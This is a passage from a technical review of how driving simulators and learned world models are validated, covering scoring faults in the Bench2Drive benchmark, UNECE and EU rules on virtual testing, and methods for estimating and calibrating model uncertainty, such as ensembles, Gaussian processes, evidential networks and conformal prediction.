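Aich and colleagues then tested the uncertainty-weighted error on two small physical vehicles. Indoors, a wheeled robot drove short tests with traffic lights and moving toys that crossed its path. Outdoors, a radio-controlled car followed a longer route over uneven ground, with five turns and three pedestrians crossing. The weighted error correlated most strongly with all five measures of driving indoors. Outdoors, it was the best predictor of the success rate, but the unweighted error better predicted the driving score. These tests extend the results beyond CARLA, but the researchers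 leave full-size cars to future work.

### A benchmark score that rewarded standing still

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found faults in how Bench2Drive scores both comfort and driving. The faults in the driving score matter to anyone who checks a metric against it, because that check assumes the score is sound.

The comfort score compares acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with limits taken from human driving. The code was written for ten measurements a second, but CARLA records twenty, which doubled the calculated jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates appear about 57 times too high. As a result, moving cars failed limits that a human driver would have met. The score also counted seconds of comfortable driving instead of metres, so a stuck car kept earning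 comfort points.

Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. VAD, the model with the highest comfort score, was stationary 48% of the time and had the second-lowest driving score. Correcting the code reduced the correlation to 0.66, and scoring each stretch of road instead of each second reduced it to 0.06. The new score was designed to remove the reward for standing still, so the drop to 0.06 shows that the repair worked. It is little evidence that passengers would agree with the score.

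Comparing the simulator with the road might not have revealed that the scoring formula gives a stuck car a good score. If engineers had applied the same formula to recordings of a real car, a stuck car would have scored well there too, and the simulated and real scores would have agreed.

A separate fault in Bench2Drive's default controller affects the driving score. The controller is supposed to turn a model's planned path into steering, but it often steers towards a point on the route instead. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this behaviour for UniAD and VAD, the two models in their set that use the controller, and tested them on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. VAD's driving score hardly changed (52.37 to 52.49).

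A baseline policy that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant 18 km/h scored 48.57, within 5 points of both models' original scores. Repeated runs of a single model can also differ by about 5 points. Ten routes are a small sample, but UniAD's loss of 34 points is far larger than that variation.

The route points were also too far away in UniAD's test, typically 65 metres from the car compared with about 5 metres in the training data. Moving the point closer raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32, a 33-point gap between two models that had looked equally good. The correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive was based on published scores, so it may partly reflect the controller's steering if any of the methods scored relied on it.

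### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026 a forum hosted by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, which UNECE (2026) lists as UN Regulation No. 185, covers the official approval of vehicles before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a common standard that countries can build into their own rules.

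UNECE's proposed technical regulation, *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also document a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle can drive safely, and monitor vehicles after release. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the draft relied on this kind of safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures. UNECE (2026) lists guidance, dated 13 November 2026, on how manufacturers and authorities should apply the rules, including those on test environments.

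The EU has had its own rules since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), amended in March 2026, covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Manufacturers have to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines by comparison with human-driven vehicles in similar services and situations. The regulation provides criteria for judging validation results, specifically including those from "virtual toolchains", the simulation programs that a manufacturer uses together. A separate part of the technical annexes covers the credibility of these toolchains, including the documents that a manufacturer has to supply.

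Lambertenghi and colleagues report that UNECE's guidelines on testing methods recommend comparing virtual with physical tests, and call for manufacturers to justify relying on the simulator outside the scenarios they compared. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also checks virtual tests against physical ones, but its protocol allows simulated cars to perceive their surroundings perfectly. A good result with perfect perception can support a claim about braking or steering, but not about whether the camera would have detected a pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues leave it to future research to turn such general requirements into measurable limits on how far simulation and reality may differ.

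A simulator that matches the road in every tested scenario may not match it in scenarios that nobody thought to test. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian in fog. The standard requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

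Simulation suits known hazards because engineers can vary the fog, the pedestrian's clothing and the car's speed thousands of times. It can also reveal unexpected combinations of familiar things. But if the simulator does not model reflections, no number of runs will show that the car mistakes a reflection in a polished tanker for an oncoming vehicle.

Finding hazards of that kind takes real driving. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, three million miles without a new kind of hazard are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that new kinds appear less than once in a million miles. The conclusion holds only if the software and the mix of roads stay the same and someone would have noticed any new hazard the car met.

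## How a learned model's uncertainty is estimated

Track tests and paired drives measure a simulator's average error in the scenes engineers chose to test. They don't show how far to trust a single prediction, such as where a cyclist will be in three seconds. A learned model can often estimate its own uncertainty along with the prediction. Researchers get this estimate by comparing several models, measuring how far an input lies from the training data, or training a network to output it. They mostly want to know the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

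### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models that learn the same task from the same data but start from different random weights. The models tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ widely where data are scarce, because many different functions fit equally well there.

Suppose five networks predict the stopping distance of the car approaching a stationary lorry at 54 km/h. On a familiar dry road they predict 14, 15, 14, 16 and 15 metres, with an average of 14.8 metres and a standard deviation of 0.75. On an unfamiliar wet road they predict 15, 22, 31, 18 and 27 metres, with an average of 22.6 and a standard deviation of 5.8. If the friction coefficient on the wet road is 0.4, the true distance is about 29 metres, so a car that relied on the average would brake six metres too late. Adding two standard deviations to the average gives 34 metres,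 which would leave the car enough room to stop.

In a *probabilistic* ensemble, each network i outputs a mean μᵢ and also a variance σᵢ², for the variation that remains between stops that look identical to the network. Training usually minimises (y − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²) + ½ ln σᵢ², where y is the recorded distance. A large σᵢ softens the penalty for an error but adds to the logarithm, so the best choice is a σᵢ that matches the typical error. With M networks, the variance of the combined prediction is

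Var(y) = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The mean predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose every network predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre on the dry road and 2 metres on the wet one. The total variance is 1 + 0.56 = 1.56 on the dry road and 4 + 33.8 = 37.8 on the wet road. Disagreement between the networks accounts for 36% of the variance on the dry road and 89% on the wet one. Training on recordings of more wet roads would reduce the 33.8 that comes from disagreement, but not the 4 that the networks predict.

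The split is useful only if the networks predict the aleatoric part well. *CaliBench* (2026) tested this in six video models, generating 32 videos per model for each of nine scenes with random outcomes, such as a die roll. The models produced a few of the possible outcomes far too often. A driving world model with this fault might show the car ahead braking at almost every amber light, and so understate the aleatoric part.

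Five networks also give only a rough estimate of spread. With five draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third. More networks would help, but M networks take M times as much computing to train and to run. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as generally impractical for video models, which typically have billions of parameters. And because the networks share their training data, they can all give the same wrong answer.

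### Several predictions from one network

*Dropout sampling*, the method that Aich and colleagues used, gets a spread of predictions from a single network by running it repeatedly on the same input, with different random parts switched off each time. It needs no extra training if the network was already trained with dropout, but running it 20 times takes about 20 times the computing of a single prediction. The spread depends on how much of the network is switched off, and engineers usually fix that share in advance, so the spread need not shrink as the network trains on more data.

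Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the network's weights, given the data. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. The *Laplace approximation* takes the trained weights w\* and measures how sharply the training loss curves around them. It then treats the weights as normally distributed,

w ~ N(w\*, H⁻¹),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data have pinned that weight down and its variance is small. If the loss is nearly flat, many other values would have fitted as well. Engineers draw several sets of weights from this distribution and measure how much the predictions differ.

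The method works on an already trained network, but for a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Practical versions therefore keep only part of H, such as the part for the last layer. *Variational* methods instead learn a mean and a variance for every weight during training, which roughly doubles the number of parameters. Simple versions treat the weights as independent, which can make them too confident between two separate groups of data, such as on wet roads when the training recordings cover only dry roads and snow.

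### Distance from the training data

A *Gaussian process* computes uncertainty from the positions of the training examples. It relies on a kernel k, a function that gives the correlation between the outputs at two inputs. A common choice is k(z, z′) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ sets how far the influence of one example reaches. For a new input z and training inputs Z, the variance is

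u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z),

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ allows for noise. With a single training example and almost no noise, this reduces to 1 − k². The variance is then 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Further examples nearby would lower it.

The variance formula contains no recorded outputs, so for a given kernel the variance reflects only where the data lie. The time needed for exact computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. Raw camera images also make poor inputs, since two pictures of the same street can differ in nearly every pixel.

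Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* by applying the formula to the internal features of a trained robot policy, with at most about 10,000 examples. They compared this method with measuring the disagreement between two separately trained policies. Over 15 rounds of further training, the faster of their two Gaussian-process scores took about 15 minutes on a graphics processor, and the two-policy score took about 15 hours, including the time to train the second policy.

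Simpler methods measure distance directly. One takes the distance to the nearest training examples. Another, the *Mahalanobis distance*, measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, allowing for how its features vary together:

D = √[(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)],

where m is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. Suppose recorded cars drive at 50 km/h on average with a gap of 30 metres, both with standard deviations of 10 (km/h and metres), and that speed and gap have a correlation of 0.8. A car at 70 km/h with a gap of 50 metres has a distance of 2.1. At the same speed with a gap of 10 metres the distance is 6.3, because fast cars in the data rarely follow so closely.

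All of these methods fail if the network maps an unfamiliar object onto familiar features. If a mobile crane produces the same features as an ordinary lorry, its distance from the lorries in the data is zero. The methods also need to score the action together with the scene. The data may include full throttle and queues of stationary cars but never the two together, and a score computed from the scene alone cannot detect that.

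An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to an error. Keller and colleagues' Gaussian-process scores identified heavily reworded instructions almost perfectly, even though the correct actions had not changed.

### Networks that output their own uncertainty

An *evidential* network outputs an amount of evidence for each possible outcome. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, build this into the part of a world model that predicts the next state. Suppose the outcomes are that the car ahead brakes, keeps its speed or changes lane. The network gives evidence eᵢ for each of the K outcomes, with a total of S. With a fixed prior weight W, the doubt u and the predicted probabilities Pᵢ are

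u = W/(W + S) and Pᵢ = (1 − u)(eᵢ/S) + u/K.

Suppose W is 2 and 90% of the evidence favours braking. If the total evidence is 198, the doubt is 0.01 and the predicted probability of braking is 89%. If the total is only 2, the doubt is 0.5 and the probability drops to 62%, because half of the probability is now split evenly among the three outcomes. Wen and colleagues point out that the usual DreamerV3 model in effect assigns 198 units of evidence to every transition, including ones that never occurred in training.

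Fitting the recorded transitions does not determine the total evidence, so engineers add a penalty that pulls it towards zero. Evidence for familiar transitions stays high because lowering it would worsen the fit, while evidence elsewhere can fall towards zero. Calculating the doubt requires no extra parameters or second prediction, but engineers have to train the world model this way from the start. The doubt measures missing support, so a value of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of error.

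Wen and colleagues compared many uncertainty estimates by replacing the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. They divided the average uncertainty under random actions by the average under the true actions, so a ratio of 1 means the average did not change. The table gives results for cheetah, a simulated running body, in two of their four world models.

| Estimate | Added cost | DreamerV3 | OC-STORM |
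|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the world model itself | None | 2.33 | 4.30 |
| Separate evidential network | 10% more parameters | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Ensemble of small networks | 52% more parameters | 1.04 | 2.18 |
| Dropout sampling | 20 predictions | 1.04 | 2.95 |
| Laplace approximation | 20 predictions | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4% more parameters | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Nearest training examples | 240% more parameters | 0.95 | 0.98 |

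The ratio favours estimates that start close to zero. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a ratio of 3, while a rise from 1.1 to 1.3 gives 1.18, though both may separate good rollouts from bad ones equally well. Ratios below 1 are clearer failures, because the estimated uncertainty fell when the actions stopped making sense.

Mei and colleagues instead train a small extra network to estimate, for each small patch of a video model's output, the probability q that the patch lies within a chosen distance of the real recording. They train one version on the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the patch was close enough and 0 if it was not. If the true chance is p, the average score is lowest when q equals p, so overconfidence and underconfidence both raise it. The extra network takes much less compute than an ensemble of video models. But its output combines both kinds of uncertainty, so a low value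 could mean that the car ahead might turn either way or that the video model has hardly seen such a car.

### Ranking, scale and coverage

An uncertainty estimate can rank situations correctly and still misjudge the size of the errors. If the five networks' typical errors are really 2 metres on the dry road and 15 metres on the wet one, their standard deviations of 0.75 and 5.8 metres rank the two roads correctly, but both are about 2.6 times too small. Correct *ranking* is enough to decide which rollouts to discard, but a car that adds a safety margin to its stopping distance also needs the right *scale*. A third property is *coverage*, which means that intervals contain the true value as often as stated, for example in 90% of cases.

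Researchers often use a rank correlation to measure whether uncertainty tends to be higher where error is larger. If they record only success or failure, they can use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen success. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Doubling every uncertainty changes neither measure, so neither can show whether the scale is right. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) nevertheless treats a significant rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy as demonstrating calibration.

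Uncertainty estimates also rank kinds of task by risk of failure better than they rank cases of the same kind. Across ten tasks, Keller and colleagues' less computationally demanding Gaussian-process score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with how often the robot failed, and the two-policy ensemble reached 0.75. A simple count of the training demonstrations for each task did better, at 0.82. Between starting positions within a task, the AUROC for failure was only 0.57 for the Gaussian process and 0.55 for the ensemble. Chance partly explains these low scores, because 44% of the variation in outcomes at that stage came from repeated runs of the same situation. In driving, such an estimate might show that a model is weak on snow but not which snowy bend it will get wrong.

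Engineers can check the scale of a predicted standard deviation σ by dividing each error by its σ and averaging the squares. The average should be close to 1. In the stopping example it would be nearly 7, and multiplying every σ by 2.6 would correct it. The same correction may not work for another model or task. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) divides disagreement by a typical error from held-out data, because a disagreement of 0.5 can be high in one domain and low in another.

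The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the usual measure of how closely stated probabilities match actual accuracy. Engineers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If 800 predictions at 95% confidence are right 92% of the time, and 200 at 70% confidence are right 50% of the time, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064. The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any group, here 0.20.

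A model that assigns 90% confidence to every prediction and is right 90% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, yet its confidence cannot be used to tell good predictions from bad ones. Mei and colleagues' results show a milder form of this problem. They report low calibration errors for all three versions of their extra network, but in two of them the correlation between confidence and the size of the video error was only −0.37 and −0.17.

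Coverage is the easiest to measure, since engineers only need to count how often the true value falls inside the predicted interval. They should also report the interval's width, because a forecast that the car will stop somewhere within the next kilometre is almost always correct but too vague to be useful.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns almost any model's errors into a bound with a stated coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the split version, which is the most widely used because it is simple and needs little computation. Engineers set aside recordings that they did not use in training. Suppose these contain 99 stops. For each stop, the engineers calculate how much further the car travelled than the model predicted, then sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.

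According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the bound is the error in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where n is the number of errors, α is the permitted rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3 metres, a predicted stopping distance of 15 metres becomes an upper bound of 18.

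This works because, if nothing distinguishes the next stop from the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th when all 100 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the bound only if it ranks 91st or later, which has a probability of 10%.

The argument makes no assumptions about the model, so a poor model gets a wide bound. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied the method to 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes, a driving dataset. The predictor held each road user's speed and heading constant for six seconds. With 1,000 calibration errors, the method achieved the intended 90% coverage with a 24-metre-radius circle around each predicted position. A planner that had to avoid circles this large could hardly cross a junction.

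Dividing each calibration error by the model's uncertainty gives a bound with a larger margin where the model is less certain. If the 90th smallest ratio in the calibration data is 2.2, the five-network ensemble's upper bound is 14.8 + 2.2 × 0.75 = 16.5 metres on the dry road and 22.6 + 2.2 × 5.8 = 35.4 metres on the wet road.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, so a particular set can give less. In the nuScenes test, only 55% of sets of 1,000 errors gave at least 90% coverage, though most of the others fell just short. Increasing the radius to 26.2 metres raised the share that reached 90% coverage to 99.7%.

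The 90% coverage is also an average over situations. If wet roads make up 5% of the stops, the bound could fail on every one of them and still reach 90% overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each kind of input without assumptions about the data. High coverage also takes a lot of data. A 99.9% bound requires at least 999 calibration errors, because with fewer the formula calls for a rank beyond the largest error, which makes the bound infinite.

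### When the calibration data no longer match the road

The argument about ranks depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. Calibrating in summer and driving in winter breaks this assumption, because winter errors tend to be larger and so tend to rank above the summer ones. The 99 errors also should not all come from consecutive moments of one drive, because a single wet afternoon would then determine the bound.

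In the nuScenes study, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made little difference, because the errors of this simple predictor depend on how road users move rather than on the city. But when it was calibrated on road users going straight and tested on turning ones, a nominal 90% bound covered only 66.9% of cases. Adding 8 metres to the radius, for a total of about 31 metres, restored coverage to 91.8%. All the corrections tested for such shifts require engineers to specify the size of the shift in advance, and engineers who could do that reliably would probably already have data on turning.

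*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a similar correction to keep a planner clear of other moving agents. Its guarantee, too, holds only if the errors change by no more than a set limit.

Adaptive methods reweight the calibration errors or update the bound over time. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two kinds of weighting. If only the mix of inputs changes, for example from mostly dry to mostly wet roads, engineers can give more weight to the errors from wet roads. This works if they know the new mix and if a wet road still behaves as it did in the calibration data. For gradual drift, they can give more weight to recent errors.

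Online methods, such as the one Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, widen the bound after each miss and narrow it a little after each success. With a 90% target, a miss moves the setting nine times as far as a success does. The long-run miss rate then approaches 10% even if conditions keep changing. But the bound widens only after a miss, which in traffic could be a collision.

Training a policy can break exchangeability even if the roads stay the same. Suppose engineers calibrate a world model's error bound on recordings of human driving and then train a policy inside the model. Training shifts the policy towards actions whose results the model predicts to be better than they are, so the model's errors on the policy's driving no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration errors. A bound that held for 90% of the human driving may hold for far less of the policy's driving. Engineers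 can recalibrate on drives by the new policy, but they have to do it again whenever further training changes the policy.

### Predicting hallucinations in a world model

A world model's *hallucination* is a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) looks for signs of hallucination inside the model. The paper's world model has 350 million parameters and learned from 200 simulated tasks, including robot arms and arcade games. An encoder compresses each image into a code, a dynamics network predicts the next code from the past and the action, and a decoder turns the code back into an image.

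Each part of the model can fail differently. When the model received an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder could reproduce it with the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics network may generate the same future whatever the agent does. Longer rollouts can also drift into impossible events, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang propose three predictors of these failures, none of which needs labels or further training:

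- The *tokenizer residual* is ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, where ẑ is the predicted code. The model decodes ẑ into an image and encodes that image again. A large change suggests that the image is unlike those the encoder learned from.
- *Flow instability* uses the fact that the dynamics network turns random noise into a code over several steps, with an estimate of the final code at each step. The predictor measures how much this estimate still changes in the second half of the steps.
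- *Inter-seed variance* repeats the prediction from different random noise, with the same past and action, and measures how much the resulting codes vary.

Fast movement raises all three predictors, so the researchers divided each by the average amount of motion in the task. They tested the predictors on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. The rank correlation with rollout quality was about −0.80 for each predictor, so higher values went with worse rollouts. They also calculated the AUROC for two failures, ignored actions and diverging scenes. An action counts as ignored if shuffling the actions raises the prediction error by no more than 10%, and a scene counts as diverging if the rollout is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

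| Predictor | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The predictors clearly beat the simpler measures for ignored actions. For diverging scenes, they hardly improve on the amount of motion, perhaps because of how divergence is defined. Repeating the last frame is very accurate when almost nothing moves, so a rollout of a nearly still scene can easily count as diverging. Dividing by motion would build the amount of motion into all three predictors, and doing so raised the score of flow instability from 0.854 to 0.939.

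The AUROC figures also seem to reflect differences between tasks rather than between moments in a rollout. The number of training frames is the same for every sequence in a task, so its AUROC within a task could only be 0.5. The predictors, like the robot scores of Keller and colleagues, may therefore be better at identifying badly modelled tasks than the moment when a rollout goes wrong.

The tokenizer residual responds to new environments. It averaged 3.9 on ten tasks the model had never seen, and fell to 1.0 after the model was trained on data from those tasks.

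Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors. They treat inter-seed variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but this measure may be especially unreliable in traffic. At an amber light, a good world model should generate varied futures, so the variance would be high no matter how much data the model had.

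## When uncertainty estimates miss the model's errors

The networks in an ensemble share their training data and usually their design, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose engineers train five networks to predict stopping distances, using only recordings from dry roads. For a car at 54 km/h, the networks predict 14 to 16 metres. The car then drives onto ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, where it needs about 115 metres to stop. The networks may still predict about 15 metres, because nothing in the recordings links ice to longer stops. They would then disagree as little as they did on the dry road, even though their predictions were about 100 metres too short.

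### Why the members of an ensemble agree

In a linear model, the disagreement can depend entirely on the starting weights. Suppose the predicted stopping distance is a weighted sum of inputs, and one input is 1 on ice and 0 elsewhere. In dry-road recordings this input is always 0, so its weight never affects the error and training never changes it. Each model keeps the random weight it started with. If developers draw the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the predictions on ice will differ by about 0.1 metres, but with a standard deviation of 50 metres they will differ by about 50 metres, even though the data are the same.

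*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a general version of this for linear models with more weights than training examples. The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct epistemic variance, where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ is the standard deviation of the weights considered plausible before seeing the data. With α = 0.1 and τ = 50, the ensemble's variance is 1/250,000 of the correct value. Real driving networks are not linear, and they might carry over something useful from wet roads to icy ones, but their disagreement on ice could still depend on training settings unrelated to ice.

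Shared errors can also make an ensemble report the wrong kind of uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of ten networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and flattens out on the right, with a lot of noise. Regularisation, which discourages networks from fitting very complicated functions, made all ten smooth over the oscillations. They therefore agreed with one another on the left and treated the missed oscillations as noise. The ensemble reported low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty on the left, when the opposite was true. An engineer would conclude that more data could not help.

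Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks on 20 fresh datasets from the same source. The predictions of these networks varied more than those of the ensemble, because members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same data and differ only through the randomness of training. Training each member on a different resample of the data only partly corrected the underestimate.

Ensembles can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) reports that ensembles did not disagree more on out-of-distribution data than on familiar data once the uncertainty of the individual networks was taken into account. Wen and colleagues trained world models on a maze, then opened a sealed door to a room whose walls looked like those elsewhere. With DreamerV3, an ensemble of separately trained world models usually gave frames of the new room lower uncertainty than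 familiar ones. Its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.21, so a runtime monitor using this score would have done worse than guessing. The familiar walls led to sharp predictions, even though the layout was new. Wen and colleagues' own evidence-based estimate reached 0.77 with DreamerV3 and between 0.82 and 0.96 with three other world models.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

An ensemble that detects an unfamiliar situation at the start of a rollout may not keep detecting it as the rollout continues. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the recurrent world model behind the Dreamer algorithms. The model makes its predictions in terms of a *latent state*, a compact code for what the camera has shown.

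They used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. For each task and each of two types of latent state, they trained five models from different random starts, with a million environment steps each. A separate ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement among their predictions served as the uncertainty estimate.

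The researchers picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest from each trained model's rollouts, then ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. To measure the true error, they trained a decoder to read the body's position from the latent state. They then ran the same actions in the physics simulator from the same starting position and compared the simulator's positions with the decoded ones. Adding the decoder hardly changed how well the policies performed.

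The error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, and in those from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same low level.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*: the world model's predictions drift towards latent states that were common in training, regardless of what would really have happened. If a driving model behaved this way, a rollout might begin with a car sliding on ice and show it driving normally in its lane a second later, when the real car would still be sliding. Five networks would make similar predictions about what the normally driving car does next, and those predictions could well be right for a car in that state. Disagreement between the networks measures uncertainty about the next step from the imagined state, so it cannot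 reveal that the imagined state is already wrong.

The drift also affects the predicted rewards. In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per trained model, the world model consistently predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the physics simulator. When it received a new image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. The common latent states seem to come largely from a policy that is performing well, so drifting back to them raises the predicted return. A policy trained on such rollouts could learn that a skid barely lowers its return because the car always recovers. Penalizing disagreement would do little to prevent this, since disagreement has already fallen by then.

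Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The unfamiliar starting states were chosen from many for having the highest disagreement, so disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. This does not explain the familiar starts, where the error grew while disagreement stayed flat. The physics simulator also replayed actions that the policy had chosen for imagined states, so the policy could not correct the body's balance. It would probably have earned more reward if it had seen the simulator's states. The evidence for the attractor is mostly visual, from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, and the paper describes it as an observation that still needs a formal explanation.

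Models that predict directly measured quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, tend to fail more visibly. Berger and colleagues ran an ensemble of such models on a similar simulated cheetah. Its predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar starting state, and error and disagreement rose together. This is only one example on one body, but earlier research on such models also found that disagreement helped indicate the error of a whole rollout. If the same difference holds in driving, disagreement would be more useful for a simulator that predicts vehicles' positions and speeds than for one that generates video from a latent state.

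Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates cannot fix this, and that researchers will have to change how the model builds its latent states. They suggest several ways to do so but do not test them.

### Actions unlike those in the training data

How well an uncertainty estimate ranks a model's errors depends on the policy's actions as well as its situation. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, trained five predictors of one type, PreJEPA, on the simulated cheetah and measured how well their disagreement ranked their errors. With actions close to those of a trained policy, the rank correlation was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). With random actions it was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080), which is no better than chance. A further test varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from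 the training data.

This result is a problem for driving because recordings of human drivers contain few of the reckless actions a policy may try in training. If disagreement tracks error only for ordinary driving, developers who check disagreement on recorded drives will overestimate how much it helps in training.

Vakalis also found an error that an overall measure of prediction quality would miss. Three models of another type, LeWorldModel, contained the cheetah's current speed in a readable form, but their predictions of how a changed action would affect its speed five steps later were worse than assuming no effect. The predicted change across all the features pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 is perfect). Only the small part that represented speed was badly wrong. A driving model could similarly predict the buildings, sky and road markings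 well and still get the effect of the brakes wrong, and an uncertainty score averaged over the whole image might barely reflect that error. The five PreJEPA predictors did not fail this badly, though they underestimated the effects of actions.

The obvious repair is to combine disagreement with the distance from the training data. Vakalis tried an equal mix of the two, which raised the rank correlation slightly for the PreJEPA predictors, by 0.024. The same formula then made the ranking slightly worse on two types of model that had played no part in designing it:

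| Score | TD-MPC2 models | LeWorldModel models |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

Disagreement alone did reasonably well here. But each correlation pools cases near to and far from the training data, so part of it may come from separating these two groups rather than from ranking errors among the unfamiliar cases. All the models also predicted the same simulated cheetah.

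### Correct ranking with the wrong scale

Disagreement can also rank a model's errors very well and still greatly understate their size. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used an ensemble of five to build a world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They subtracted the ensemble's disagreement from the reward while training a policy inside the model, and the policy walked on the real robot. In their plots, disagreement rose with the prediction error.

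Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released version of this model on ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Errors normally grow with time, so the step count alone would also rank them fairly well, but disagreement ranked them better from eight steps onwards.

The disagreement was far too small for the model's errors. If it were a correct standard deviation and the errors were normally distributed, 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% did. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 for a single step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps. A developer who penalises disagreement can correct for a constant factor with a larger penalty, but no single penalty is right for factors of both 6.6 and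 31.

One cause is that the five members share a recurrent *trunk*, the large part of the network that processes the history, and have only small output networks of their own. The trunk holds 89% of each member's parameters. If it loses the information that a foot is slipping, all five outputs lack it.

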